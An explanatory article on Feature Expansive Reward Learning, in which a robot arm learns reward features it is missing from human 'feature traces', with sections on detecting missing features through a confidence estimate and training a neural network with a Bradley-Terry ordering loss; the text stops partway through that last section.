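# Learning missing reward features from human feature traces

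## What does it mean for a reward to lack a feature?

Reward learning is the branch of robotics that studies how a robot can learn from people's behavior how they want a task done. The robot has a reward function, a formula that scores every possible way of doing the task, and it plans the motion with the best score. Designers usually build the formula from a short list of features, measurable aspects of the scene such as the height of the robot's hand above a table, and the robot learns from people how much each one counts. A feature is missing when a person cares about something that the list leaves out. In Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), the person teaches the robot the missing feature directly. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues introduced this method in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021) and extended it to robots that start with no features in *Inducing Structure in Reward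 Learning by Learning Features* (2022).

### The cup and the laptop

A robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, and its planned path passes over an open laptop. A person sees that the coffee could spill and pushes the arm aside so that the cup goes around the laptop.

The 2021 FERL paper opens with this scene, which goes back at least to 2017. That year, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues made laptop avoidance one of three tasks in a user study. Robot controllers had mostly treated a push as a disturbance. The arm gave way, then returned to its old path once the person let go. Bajcsy and colleagues argued that people push on purpose, so a push is evidence about what the reward should have been.

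A *state* s is the set of numbers that describes the scene at one instant. In the 2021 experiments, these were 27 coordinates for the positions of the robot's joints and the objects, plus the orientation of the hand. A *trajectory* τ is the sequence of states from the start of the task to its end. A *feature* φ is a function that takes a state and returns one number, such as height above the table, the angle by which the cup tilts away from upright, or closeness to the laptop. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) defines closeness to the laptop as max(0, L − d), where d is the distance to the laptop and L is the radius beyond which the laptop no longer matters. A feature's total over a trajectory, Φ(τ), is the sum of its values at every state in the trajectory.

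Each feature has a *weight* θ, which says how much it counts, and the reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum:

R(τ) = −[θ₁Φ₁(τ) + θ₂Φ₂(τ) + … + θₖΦₖ(τ)]

Because of the minus sign, features act as costs here, so a positive weight penalises high values. A positive weight on height keeps the cup low, and one on closeness keeps it away from the laptop. Papers differ on this sign convention. Bajcsy and colleagues, for instance, derive their method for a reward to be maximised but treat the same weighted sum as a cost in their experiments.

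People can teach the robot in two main ways. In a *demonstration*, the person performs the whole task, typically by guiding the slack arm from start to goal. In a *correction*, the person intervenes while the robot performs the task, as with the push in the scene.

### Where the push ends up

Suppose the robot's reward uses only two features, the height above the table and the tilt of the cup. Two trajectories of equal length keep the cup upright at the same height, but one passes over the laptop and the other goes around it. Their feature totals are identical, so they get the same reward whatever the two weights are. A reward lacks a feature when a person prefers one trajectory to another and no setting of the weights can reproduce that preference. A more complex function of the same two features would not help either. As Bobu and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper, the choice of features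 limits which rewards the robot can learn, whether a weighted sum or a neural network combines them.

The robot still has to do something with the push. Under the rule that Bajcsy and colleagues derived, it first estimates the whole trajectory that the person seems to want, by spreading the effect of the push along the rest of the planned path. Then it compares feature totals and shifts each weight accordingly:

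new weight = old weight − α × (total on the pushed trajectory − total on the planned trajectory)

Here α is a step size. Suppose the arm dips a little as it swings outward, so the height total falls from 5.0 to 4.4 while the tilt total stays the same. With α = 0.5 and an old weight of 1.0, the weight on height rises to 1.3. The robot now carries cups lower, but its reward still has no feature for avoiding the laptop, so on the next run it carries the coffee over the keyboard, lower than before. If the arm had happened to rise during the push, the robot would have learned to carry cups higher, which would have been just as irrelevant.

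If closeness to the laptop had been on the list with a weight of zero, and its total had dropped from 0.8 to 0.1, its weight would have risen to 0.35 and the robot would have started to keep its distance. The weight on height would have changed too, because human pushes are imprecise. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) calls such side effects "unintended corrections" and counters them by letting each push change only one weight. One way to choose that weight, which FERL uses, is to take the feature that changed most. On the full list that is closeness, which changed by 0.7 while height changed by 0.6, so the method updates the right weight. If closeness is missing from the list, the method attributes the whole push to height, even though the push had nothing to do with height.

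Bobu and colleagues documented the same failure on a real arm in a 2020 study. In one example, the robot's only feature was distance from the table, and a person kept pushing to hold the cup upright. A standard learner responded by changing the weight on table distance, and the robot's path began to oscillate. The researchers also asked 12 people for one push each, meant to change the hand's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. They then worked out how robots with different feature lists would have interpreted each push. Pushes meant to change an unlisted feature still moved the listed ones by amounts too large to ignore.

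Demonstrations can mislead in the same way, sometimes less visibly. Twelve people guided the arm to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, but the robot had features only for efficiency, the table and the laptop, not for the person. From one starting position, some of the paths also happened to stay clear of the laptop, and from such a path the robot inferred with high confidence that it should avoid the laptop. It would then behave acceptably until somebody moved the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop, and the confidence dropped when all 12 demonstrations were pooled. This suggests that varied demonstrations can expose such a coincidence, though only if the variation happens to occur.

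Bobu and colleagues argue that a robot can't solve this problem by keeping a probability for every possible set of weights instead of one best guess, because it still only compares the hypotheses it has. If all of them are about height and tilt but the person cares about something else, the probabilities shift among wrong answers. The robot needs a separate sign that none of its hypotheses fits. The 2020 study provides one, a confidence estimate, which FERL also uses.

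### Listing everything, or learning everything

The oldest remedy is to write a better list of features. Learning from pushes works well when the list is right. In the 2017 study, 10 participants used significantly less force and time with a robot that learned from their pushes than with one that only gave way. But for each task the researchers had given the robot two features, its velocity and the feature that participants had to correct, and they state that they assumed the relevant features were given.

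Outside a laboratory, someone has to supply the features. A household robot's designer does not know what is on the table or which of those things the owner cares about. Defining even one feature can take a lot of trial and error. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues report that the hand-engineered cost system on their off-road vehicle had taken many hours of tuning over weeks of field tests, yet it still planned routes through dense woods where a human driver kept to the path.

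The second remedy is to do without a list of hand-picked features. Inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward from demonstrated behaviour, and its early versions represented that reward as a weighted sum of such features. Deep inverse reinforcement learning, which *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) helped to establish, replaces the sum with a neural network. The network can compute a reward directly from the raw state, so it has to learn any feature that matters during training. The designer doesn't need to have thought of the laptop, as long as the raw state includes its position.

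*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) restates that inverse reinforcement learning is ill-posed because many rewards explain the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which anything the person does is optimal. A short feature list limits this ambiguity because the learner has only a few weights to determine. In the standard linear version, the learner looks for weights under which its own behaviour would produce, on average, the same feature totals as the person's. With two or three features, a handful of demonstrations can narrow the weights considerably.

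A network over dozens of raw coordinates has far more freedom. Bobu and colleagues note that if the person demonstrates one path around the laptop, the robot could instead infer that the person always keeps the cup upright or simply likes curved paths. These explanations all fit the demonstration and differ only in states it never visited, such as those where the laptop is somewhere else. Ruling out the wrong ones requires more demonstrations, and diverse ones, and the number needed grows with the number of coordinates in the state. Demonstrating with a robot arm is laborious, so in practice people give few demonstrations, and the learned reward becomes unreliable far from the paths they showed.

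### Earlier attempts to build features

In a third line of work, between using a fixed list of features and learning from the raw state, an algorithm constructs the features. An early example is MMPBoost, which Ratliff and colleagues published in 2007. It starts with a set of base features, fits their weights, and plans a path. If the features cannot express what the teacher cares about, the planned path will differ from the demonstrated one. The algorithm then trains a classifier to distinguish places on the planned path from places on the demonstrated path. It adds the classifier's output to the list as a new feature, high on the planned path and low on the demonstrated one, and repeats the process with the expanded list.

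The loop can learn useful features even when the base features are poor. In one test, the base features were a greyscale overhead photograph, five blurred copies of it and a constant. A weighted sum of these produced a nearly uniform map and straight-line paths. The first feature that MMPBoost added largely detected roads. The method's weakness is that each new feature is built to separate two particular paths, and irrelevant base features can swamp it.

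Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed this on a simulated highway. The expert driver's average speed was 2.41, on a scale where 1 was the slowest. MMPBoost averaged 1.07, no better than the same method without added features, while their own algorithm averaged 2.31. Their algorithm starts with many simple component features and, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), grows a small regression tree whose branches combine them with "and", such as "close to a police car and in a fast lane". It handles distractors better because it examines the whole state space and keeps only the combinations that help explain the expert's behavior.

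In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Choi and Kim also combined yes-or-no features, but treated the task as probabilistic inference. Their prior leaves the number of combined features open, and sampling finds combinations that account for the demonstrations. On a grid of coloured objects, their method found 4 features where Levine and colleagues' algorithm produced 21, and it was more robust to the demonstrator's mistakes. Both methods need a domain expert to supply the simple components first, and Choi and Kim explicitly assume that these include everything that might affect the reward. If the components leave out the laptop, neither method can build a feature that includes it. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) removes the need for an expert to supply components by drawing candidate features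 from the states in expert trajectories, but it still relies on demonstrations of the whole task to select the relevant ones.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, asked how much damage a missing feature can do. Their smallest example is a corridor of five cells, with rewards that rise from left to right. The learner can perceive only whether it is in the middle cell. The teacher demonstrates the best behaviour, which is to go to the right-hand end and stay there. A learner that goes to the left-hand end passes through the middle just as often, so by its own measure it has copied the teacher exactly, even though it collects penalties. Better demonstrations of the best behaviour cannot fix this, because the learner cannot tell the two ends apart.

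They measure the exposure with a quantity called *teaching risk*. If the person's true weights are written as a vector of length one, the teaching risk is the length of the part of that vector that lies in directions the learner cannot perceive. For example, if the true weights on height, tilt and laptop closeness are 0.6, 0 and 0.8, and the robot has only the first two features, the risk is 0.8. If the person does not care about the laptop, the risk is zero and the missing feature is harmless. When a learner matches the teacher perfectly in the features it has, its shortfall in true reward is at most the teaching risk times the distance between the learner's and the teacher's expected feature totals.

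Haug and colleagues address this by letting the teacher add features as well as demonstrate. Each time, the teacher adds the feature that lowers the risk most. In simulated gridworlds, this clearly beat adding features at random. But the teacher picks from a fixed, finite set, so somebody must already have the laptop feature as a formula or a new sensor that can be handed over. The person at the table has neither, though she can recognise when the arm is too close to the laptop, and she can move the arm.

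FERL builds on those two abilities. Bobu and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the robot ask for data about the missing feature itself instead of trying to infer it from whole-task behaviour. When the robot detects that its list of features cannot account for the push, it asks the person to guide the arm a few times from states where the missing feature is high (the hand above the laptop) to states where it is low (the hand well clear of the laptop). A neural network learns a function of the raw state from these movements, called feature traces, and the robot adds that function to its list. The robot then returns to the original push to work out how much the new feature should count. Only a single weight on a known quantity remains to be estimated, so one push can be enough. The person has to make the extra effort of providing the traces, and she has to know which aspect of the task she was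 trying to change. Bobu and colleagues consider that knowledge a fair assumption about someone who has just pushed the arm.

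## How does the robot notice that a feature is missing?

FERL detects a missing feature with the confidence estimate from the 2020 study by Bobu and colleagues. They turned one of the constants in a standard model of human choice into a measure of how well the features fit.

### A model of imperfect choice

People do not pick the best trajectory every time, so reward learning usually assumes that they pick better ones more often. Under the *noisily rational* model, also called the Boltzmann model, a person whose preferences match the weights θ chooses trajectory τ with probability

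P(τ | θ, β) = exp(β × R(τ)) / [sum of exp(β × R(τ′)) over all possible trajectories τ′]

The number β, which is never negative, sets how strongly the reward influences the person's choice. Suppose the person has only two paths, one with a reward of −1 and the other with −3. With β = 1, the person takes the better path 88% of the time. With β = 0.1, this drops to 55%, and with β = 0, the person is equally likely to take either path.

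Most methods fix β in advance and estimate only the weights, but Bobu and colleagues estimated both. If the person in the example takes the path with reward −3, β = 1 gives that choice a probability of 12%, while β = 0.1 gives it 45%, so the choice is evidence for the lower value. If other weights score the same path well, the robot can adopt them and keep β high. But if the path scores badly under every setting of the weights, a low β is the best explanation. The robot can therefore use β as a measure of its confidence that its features account for what the person did.

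This only works if the weights have a fixed scale. Otherwise the value of β is arbitrary, because doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Bobu and colleagues require the weight vector to have length one.

### Confidence from a demonstration

When the person gives a full demonstration, the robot updates its beliefs about the weights and β together. It stores a probability b(θ, β) for each combination and revises it by Bayes' rule:

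new b(θ, β) ∝ P(τ | θ, β) × old b(θ, β)

For the three features in the 2020 experiments (efficiency, table and laptop), the researchers combined 19 weight vectors with nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, for a total of 171 hypotheses. Summing over all possible trajectories is impossible, so they used a sample of 1,500, each the best path for some random setting of the weights. They admit that no theory justifies this sample, though it worked well in practice. The robot flags a missing feature if the most probable β is below a threshold for every weight vector.

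A demonstration that leads the robot to flag a missing feature also does little harm. When β is close to zero, all weight vectors predict the demonstration about equally well, so the robot barely changes its beliefs about the weights.

Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who guided a 7-joint arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. When the task was to keep the cup away from the laptop, which the robot had a feature for, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence in the right weights. The other two passed too close to the laptop. Pooling all 12 still gave the right weights, but the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for one of the good demonstrations alone. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's own body, which the robot had no feature for, the probability was spread evenly over the weight vectors and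 concentrated on the lowest values of β.

### Confidence from a push

The joint update is too slow for a robot that has to respond while someone is holding its arm. For corrections, Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. They assume that the person first decides how the feature totals should change and then chooses a push that achieves this. Pushing takes effort, so the push should be about as small as the change allows. This gives the estimate

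β = k / [2λ × (‖a‖² − ‖a\*‖²)]

where a is the actual push, a\* is the smallest push that would produce the same feature totals, k is the number of components in a push, and λ is the price that the model puts on effort. A push that wastes little effort gets a high β.

Suppose the robot's only feature is height above the table and, for simplicity, that a push has two components, down and sideways. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes 4 units down and accidentally 0.5 sideways. The squared size of this push is 16.25. A push of 4 units straight down would have lowered the arm just as much, with a squared size of 16. The difference is 0.25. If λ = 1, β is 1 divided by this difference, so β = 4.

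Now someone who wants the cup to go around the laptop pushes 4 units sideways and 0.5 down. The squared size is again 16.25, but a push of 0.5 straight down, with a squared size of 0.25, would have had the same effect on height. The difference is 16, and β is about 0.06. Both people pushed equally hard, but most of the second push had no effect on anything the robot measures. If the robot had a feature for closeness to the laptop that changed with sideways motion, β for that feature would be 4. The 2020 method computes β separately for each feature because people tend to disturb several at once.

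FERL compares β with a threshold of 0.1, which Bobu and colleagues say they did not tune extensively. The robot records the push 100 times a second until the person lets go, but estimates β from the first reading alone. If β is above the threshold, the robot adjusts its weights as usual. If β is below it, the robot pauses the task and asks the person to teach it a new feature. The threshold would need to be checked before being used on another robot, because changing λ rescales every β. In the 2021 version of FERL, Bobu and colleagues described a Bayesian update for pushes too, but they replaced it with the push-efficiency formula in the 2022 version.

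The 2020 method could not add features, so it learned less from a push when β was low. It estimated the probability that the push concerned a known feature and scaled down the weight change accordingly. The researchers calibrated that probability using their collection of single pushes, whose purpose they knew. Pushes meant to change a feature on the robot's list had significantly higher β values than the rest (p = 0.0017). The values for unlisted features clustered near zero, while those for listed features varied widely because some people pushed more skilfully than others.

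Bobu and colleagues then tried the method live with another 12 participants. The arm either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and in half of the tasks the robot lacked a feature for the error that the participant had to correct. Each participant taught two robots, one that estimated β and one that treated every push as fully explained. The experimenters showed everyone the path to aim for, so that they all taught the same preference.

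When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β ended significantly closer to the ideal feature totals (p = 0.001), and its weights moved less along the way (p = 0.0025). When the feature was present, the two robots did not differ significantly on either measure, so estimating β did not detectably hurt learning. Participants noticed less unintended learning from the robot that estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate it as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is to be expected, since estimating β can keep the robot from learning the wrong thing but does not help it learn the missing feature.

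### False alarms and missed gaps

A low β can mean that a feature is missing, or that the person pushed clumsily. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a wrong list of features from a wrong model of how people choose.

In one of the demonstration tasks, the robot had a feature for distance from the table, and participants had to keep the cup close to the table. Because the feature adds up the distance at every instant, the best path drops to the table at once and then skims along it. Most people lowered the arm gradually, which looks more natural but scores worse. After one such demonstration, the robot could not tell which of several sets of weights was right, even though it already had the right feature. With all 12 demonstrations, it found the right weights with reasonably high confidence. FERL decides whether a feature is missing after just one push, and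 a false alarm would mean the person has to give a round of traces for something the robot can already represent.

Bobu and colleagues are more concerned about the opposite error, which they call perhaps the biggest limitation of their work. With a rich enough set of features, some combination will fit almost anything a person does, and the robot will attribute the remaining mismatch to noise. This occurred when people who were protecting their own clothes also happened to steer clear of the laptop. The same coincidence can occur with pushes. Suppose the person pushes sideways to protect a phone next to the laptop, and the robot has a feature for the laptop but none for the phone. The push looks like an efficient way to avoid the laptop, so the robot estimates a high β and never asks about the phone.

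The only remedy they see is more, and more varied, input, because a wrong explanation that fits one push will eventually fail to fit another. They tested only a few features and did not measure how quickly detection gets worse as the number of features grows. That matters for FERL, which adds a feature every time the person teaches it one.

### Features that are present but under-taught

A robot can also misjudge the importance of a feature it already has. Suppose its features include closeness to the laptop, but the person giving the demonstrations concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes the laptop at varying distances. The robot concludes that the laptop does not matter. Feature traces would not help, because the robot can already measure closeness to the laptop and instead needs better evidence about how much weight to give it.

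Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tackle this problem by giving each feature its own β. They write the reward as something to maximise, without the minus sign, so the model becomes

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂Φ₂(τ) + … + βₖθₖΦₖ(τ))

If the β for laptop closeness is near zero, the laptop term is also near zero, whatever its weight. The robot then can't tell from the demonstrations whether the person was indifferent to the laptop or just wasn't attending to it.

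To find such features, the robot checks how much each feature's total varies from one demonstration to the next. The total distance to the laptop will vary less when the person is controlling it than when they are thinking about the cup. Features differ in how much they normally vary, so Merker and colleagues simulated demonstrators who pursued every possible combination of features and recorded each feature's typical variance when the demonstrator pursued it and when they ignored it. A language model first removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task, such as distance to a fork. The robot then picks the set of neglected features that best accounts for the variances in its data.

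The robot then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that take that feature into account. When it learns from both sets, it relies on the new demonstrations for that feature and on the old ones for everything else. In simulation, the robot started with 10 demonstrations that neglected one of four features. Adding up to five targeted demonstrations improved the reward more than adding demonstrations about randomly chosen features, and nearly as much as when the robot knew for certain which feature was neglected.

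The evidence from real people is more mixed. Twelve participants taught a Franka arm under three conditions: the robot gave no guidance, showed them the best path under its current reward, or named the neglected feature. Only naming the feature improved the learned reward, by about 2% of the range between the worst and best test trajectories. The other two conditions made it slightly worse. But the robot used its selective weighting only in the naming condition, where it was reasonable to assume what people were attending to. When Merker and colleagues switched the weighting off, the demonstrations from the naming condition also made the reward worse. When they applied it to all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing what each demonstration is about. Naming the feature also didn't reduce the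 participants' workload, and as many preferred seeing the robot's path as preferred being told the feature.

Asking for more demonstrations also means more work for someone who has already struggled to give them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the same diagnosis but has the robot show two trajectories and ask which one the person prefers. A robot that asks such questions normally starts from what it learned from the demonstrations, so it uses the first few questions to correct mistakes about the neglected feature. In this method, before asking any questions, the robot keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, discards those for the neglected ones, and pulls the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. This concentrates its uncertainty on the neglected features, so the standard rule of asking the most informative question selects pairs of trajectories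 that differ in them.

In simulation, this raised the reward by an average of 13.0% over the standard method after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a kitchen scene with two neglected features. When only one feature was neglected, telling the simulated person to focus on it made performance peak early and then decline, because answers about that feature alone don't show how to balance it against the others.

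With 12 real participants and ten questions per task, the edited beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and combining them helped more than expected from their separate effects. Explanations also lowered the workload that participants reported. Merker and colleagues compared these participants with those who had given demonstrations in the earlier study. Answering questions was much less physically demanding than giving demonstrations (3.8 against 31.7 on a standard workload questionnaire), but overall workload did not differ significantly.

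In both user studies the experimenters supplied the correct diagnosis, so the results show how well people respond to a good question but not how reliably the robot finds one. In simulations of the second method, when the robot mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discarded a good estimate and performed worse until the person's answers had replaced it. Neither method can diagnose a feature that is absent from the list, because the robot has no function for that feature and so can't compute its variance. If the person is protecting a phone that the robot cannot represent, the listed features may well vary from one demonstration to the next, and the robot would presumably ask about one of those instead.

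## What is a feature trace, and how does a person give one?

To teach the robot about closeness to the laptop, the person guides its hand outwards from directly above the laptop until she is comfortable with the distance. The sequence of states the robot records along the way is one feature trace. She then gives a few more, starting at other heights and moving in other directions.

Bobu and colleagues define a feature trace ξ as a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ along which the value of the feature never rises:

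φ(sᵢ) ≥ φ(sⱼ) for every i < j

The robot has no function for φ yet, so it cannot check this and has to rely on the person. She doesn't need to be exact. If the hand drifts back towards the laptop for a moment, a few pairs of states end up in the wrong order, but most are still right.

The robot cannot compare states on different traces using the inequality alone. Bobu and colleagues therefore add the convention that, unless the person says otherwise, every trace starts where the feature is highest in the whole domain and ends where it is lowest. On a scale from 0 to 1, each trace runs from 1 down to 0, so all traces share two reference points.

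A trace doesn't show how much the person cares about the feature or whether she wants it high or low. The robot learns both afterwards, from the push that prompted the lesson or from demonstrations. For all six features that Bobu and colleagues taught, the robot was supposed to avoid high values.

### How a trace differs from a demonstration

A good demonstration never moves the cup over the laptop or tips it over, so it gives the robot no examples of the states the person wants it to avoid. A trace starts in those states and doesn't have to accomplish the task. In one experiment by Bobu and colleagues, traces were also about half as long as demonstrations, averaging 31 states compared with 61.

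A trace can also end where no good demonstration would go. Suppose the person wants the cup kept low and away from the laptop. A laptop trace can still finish half a metre above the table, because only the distance from the laptop matters in that trace. In a demonstration, she would have to balance the cup's height against its distance from the laptop.

The robot can also get finer information from a trace than from a demonstration. It learns how each state in the trace compares with every other state, rather than learning only that the whole trajectory was good and having to work out which states were responsible.

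Guiding a real robot into bad states can cause damage, such as spilling a full cup on a laptop. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, collect traces in extended reality, where a virtual robot can enter such states without damaging anything. They also let people make traces by moving the objects instead of the robot.

### Why the person doesn't give scores

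The most direct way to teach a feature would be to show the person some states, ask her for the feature's value in each, and fit a function to the answers. Bobu and colleagues rejected this because the robot would need very many values and because people are unreliable at putting numbers on their preferences.

Traces take less effort because one movement puts many states in order. A trace of 31 states contains 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, and the person doesn't have to consider each pair individually.

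The evidence on reliability comes from other kinds of judgement, where people compared two items at a time instead of moving a robot. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found in experiments on a variety of tasks that scores were often significantly noisier per answer than comparisons. Scores are also poorly calibrated, since some people mark generously and others cautiously, and the same person's marking may change over time.

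In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators scored aesthetic quality from 1 to 5, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another. When they compared pairs instead, their rankings were slightly closer to the group's consensus, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants judged captions faster and more consistently by comparing them than by rating them.

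However, one score on a 100-point scale can hold far more information than one comparison. The 2014 paper found that comparisons gave more accurate estimates than scores only when the noise in the comparisons was low enough.

Traces omit some of that information, because the order of the values does not determine the distances between them. Let d be the horizontal distance from the laptop in metres. The function max(0, 0.3 − d) and its square put the states of any trace in the same order. But at 15 cm, the first has fallen to 50% of its maximum and the second to 25%. No number of traces from the highest value to the lowest can distinguish the two functions, so the shape the robot learns between those values depends partly on the neural network and how it is trained.

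### Six features and how to teach them

In experiments by Bobu and colleagues, an expert taught six features to a real 7-joint robot arm. The researchers wrote a formula for each feature to measure how accurately the robot had learned it, but the robot received only the traces. All distances in the table are in metres.

| Feature | Formula | Where a trace starts | Where it goes and stops |
|---|---|---|---|
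| Distance from the table | height of the hand above the table | high above the table | down to the tabletop |
| Cup upright | 1 − u, where u is 1 when the hand points straight up and −1 when it points straight down | cup upside down | rotates until the cup is upright |
| Laptop | max(0, 0.3 − d), where d is the horizontal distance to the laptop | above the middle of the laptop | outwards, to a distance of 0.3 |
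| Laptop in a new location | same as above | same, with the laptop in various places | same as above |
| Distance from a person | max(0, 0.3 − √(x² + (y/3)²)), where x is the distance to the side and y the distance in front | right in front of the person | outwards, to the edge of an ellipse |
| Between two objects | max(0, 0.2 − min(0.8 × distance to the line between the objects, distance to the first, distance to the second)) | above an object, or between the two | mostly outwards, away from the objects and the line |

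The cup formula gives 0 for an upright cup, 1 for a cup on its side and 2 for an upside-down cup. The teacher covers this range by turning the cup over and then righting it, either by moving the arm or by rotating only the hand.

The laptop formula doesn't include height, so a hand 10 cm above the laptop scores the same as one 60 cm above it. The teacher conveys this by starting traces at different heights, and the robot treats all the starting points as equally bad. She stops at a horizontal distance of 30 cm because the value reaches zero there. If she continued to 60 cm, the robot would learn that the laptop matters up to that distance and would stay farther away than necessary.

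If the laptop stays in one place during teaching, distance from the laptop and distance from that spot on the table are identical in every trace. The teacher therefore gives traces with the laptop in several places. Bobu and colleagues then put the laptop in a new place to test which distance the robot had learned. They collected 40 traces for this feature, 40 for the one about two objects, and 20 for each of the others.

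The feature for distance from a person keeps the arm farther away in front of someone than at their side. In the formula, distance to the front counts for a third as much as distance to the side, so the value reaches zero at 90 cm in front but at 30 cm to the side. A hand 30 cm away scores 0.2 in front of the person and zero at their side. The teacher conveys this difference by making her traces longer when she moves the hand straight out in front of the person than when she moves it out to the side.

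Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that these traces fit the definition only roughly. For example, height above the table keeps increasing as far as the arm can reach, so a teacher who starts at a convenient height starts below the maximum.

### What makes a set of traces informative

A single trace is as ambiguous as a single demonstration. Suppose the person gives one laptop trace, starting above the laptop and moving left. The hand moves away from the laptop and towards the left side of the table at the same time, so a function that is high on the right side of the table and low on the left also fits the trace. A second trace, towards the right, rules that function out. If the person lifted the hand in both traces, a function that is high near the table and low farther up would still fit. They could rule it out with a trace at a constant height.

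Each new trace helps to the extent that it rules out a wrong explanation the earlier ones left open. Bobu and colleagues therefore say that giving the same trace ten times is no different from giving it once, because the copies contain the same states in the same order. For distance from the table, they found a few different starting positions helpful but did not consider it necessary to cover the whole space.

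A person can easily think of useful ways to vary the traces for distance from an object, such as moving outwards in all directions and starting at several heights. Bobu and colleagues expect this to be harder for a feature such as slowing down near objects.

### When a trace starts or stops partway

The sixth feature involves two objects on the table. The arm should avoid passing over either of them and, less strictly, should avoid passing between them. A person can teach the robot to avoid the objects with traces that start above one of them and move outwards. To teach it to avoid the gap, the person could start between the objects and move away at right angles to the line that joins them. By default, though, the robot would assume that the feature is at its maximum at the start of that trace, and would learn that passing between the objects is as bad as passing over them.

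To prevent this, Bobu and colleagues let the person attach *relative values* to the start and end of a trace. Each is a percentage of the feature's range, from 0 at the minimum to 100 at the maximum. If she thinks the gap is half as bad as the objects, she labels the start 50. If she stops before the feature reaches its minimum, she can label the end above 0. Without labels, the robot uses 100 for the start and 0 for the end.

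The person can also teach the robot about the gap by moving its hand along the line between the objects, at several heights, and giving the start and end of each trace the same label. Or she can start above one object, move towards the other, and then turn away at a right angle. This route goes from the worst place, through the gap, to a place where the feature no longer matters, so she can keep the default labels.

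The printed formula for this feature doesn't quite match its description. A point is never farther from the line than from the objects at the line's ends, so the distance to the line always determines the result. A hand midway between the objects therefore scores the full 0.2, the same as a hand directly above one of them. Based on the description, the midway score should be lower, and the advice to label traces that start between the objects implies the same.

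Relative values are also useful when the feature doesn't fall steadily along any path from its maximum to the region the person wants to teach. Suppose she wants a single feature for closeness to electronics, and she minds the cup passing over her phone half as much as over her laptop. If the phone is at the far end of the table from the laptop, the feature falls to zero between them and then rises again, so no single trace can cover both. She can start a separate trace above the phone and label its start 50.

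With percentages, the person again has to give the kind of number that traces were meant to avoid, but at most two per trace. People may well differ as much in how they use this scale as annotators do with a five-point one. That matters less here than when researchers pool scores from many people, because the robot only needs one person to be consistent across her own traces. In the experiments, only an expert taught the feature that needed relative values, so the results don't show how well other people would choose them.

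### What the person has to know

The person has to know which aspect of the task she means, where it is highest, so she can choose a start, and where it stops mattering, so she can choose an end. For the laptop, the start is obvious, but the end is less obvious. The end came from the formula in the laboratory, but there is no formula at home, so the place where she stops defines the radius.

This makes careless stopping hard to detect. If she stops at 20 cm on one side of the laptop and 40 cm on the other, the traces look the same whether she wants a lopsided zone, like the one around a person, or wasn't paying attention.

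Some preferences are too abstract to teach with feature traces, even when the person knows what she wants. Bobu and colleagues give the example of comfort. Someone may be sure that the robot makes her uncomfortable and still not know where to put the arm to begin a trace.

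## How does a neural network learn a feature from traces?

From the person's traces, the robot must learn a function that gives the feature's value in every state, including states that no trace passed through. Bobu and colleagues use a neural network φ(s), which takes the numbers that describe a state and returns one non-negative number. The network's parameters start out random, and training adjusts them until its values fit the two assumptions behind feature traces, namely that the feature falls along every trace and that all traces share the same highest and lowest values.

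### Turning traces into comparisons

The robot pairs each state with every later state on the same trace. In each pair, the earlier state should have the higher value. A trace of four states, s₀ to s₃, gives six pairs: s₀ with each of the other three, s₁ with s₂ and s₃, and s₂ with s₃.

The pairs give the network an order but no values to copy, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Bobu and colleagues use this one:

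P(s ≻ s′) = exp φ(s) / [exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′)]

P(s ≻ s′) is the probability that s has a higher feature value than s′. It depends only on the gap between the two values, φ(s) − φ(s′), so adding the same amount to every value doesn't change the probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 5 gives 99%.

The rule is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952, which can estimate players' strength from the results of their games. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), statisticians soon began to predict a player's ability from measurable characteristics. Springall used a weighted sum in 1973, and De Soete and Winsberg used flexible curves called splines in 1993. FERL applies the model to states instead of players and uses a neural network instead of a weighted sum or splines.

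### The ordering loss

A loss is a number that measures how badly a network fits its data, and training tries to make it smaller. The *ordering loss* adds up a penalty for every ordered pair:

L_ord = −[sum of log P(s ≻ s′) over all ordered pairs]

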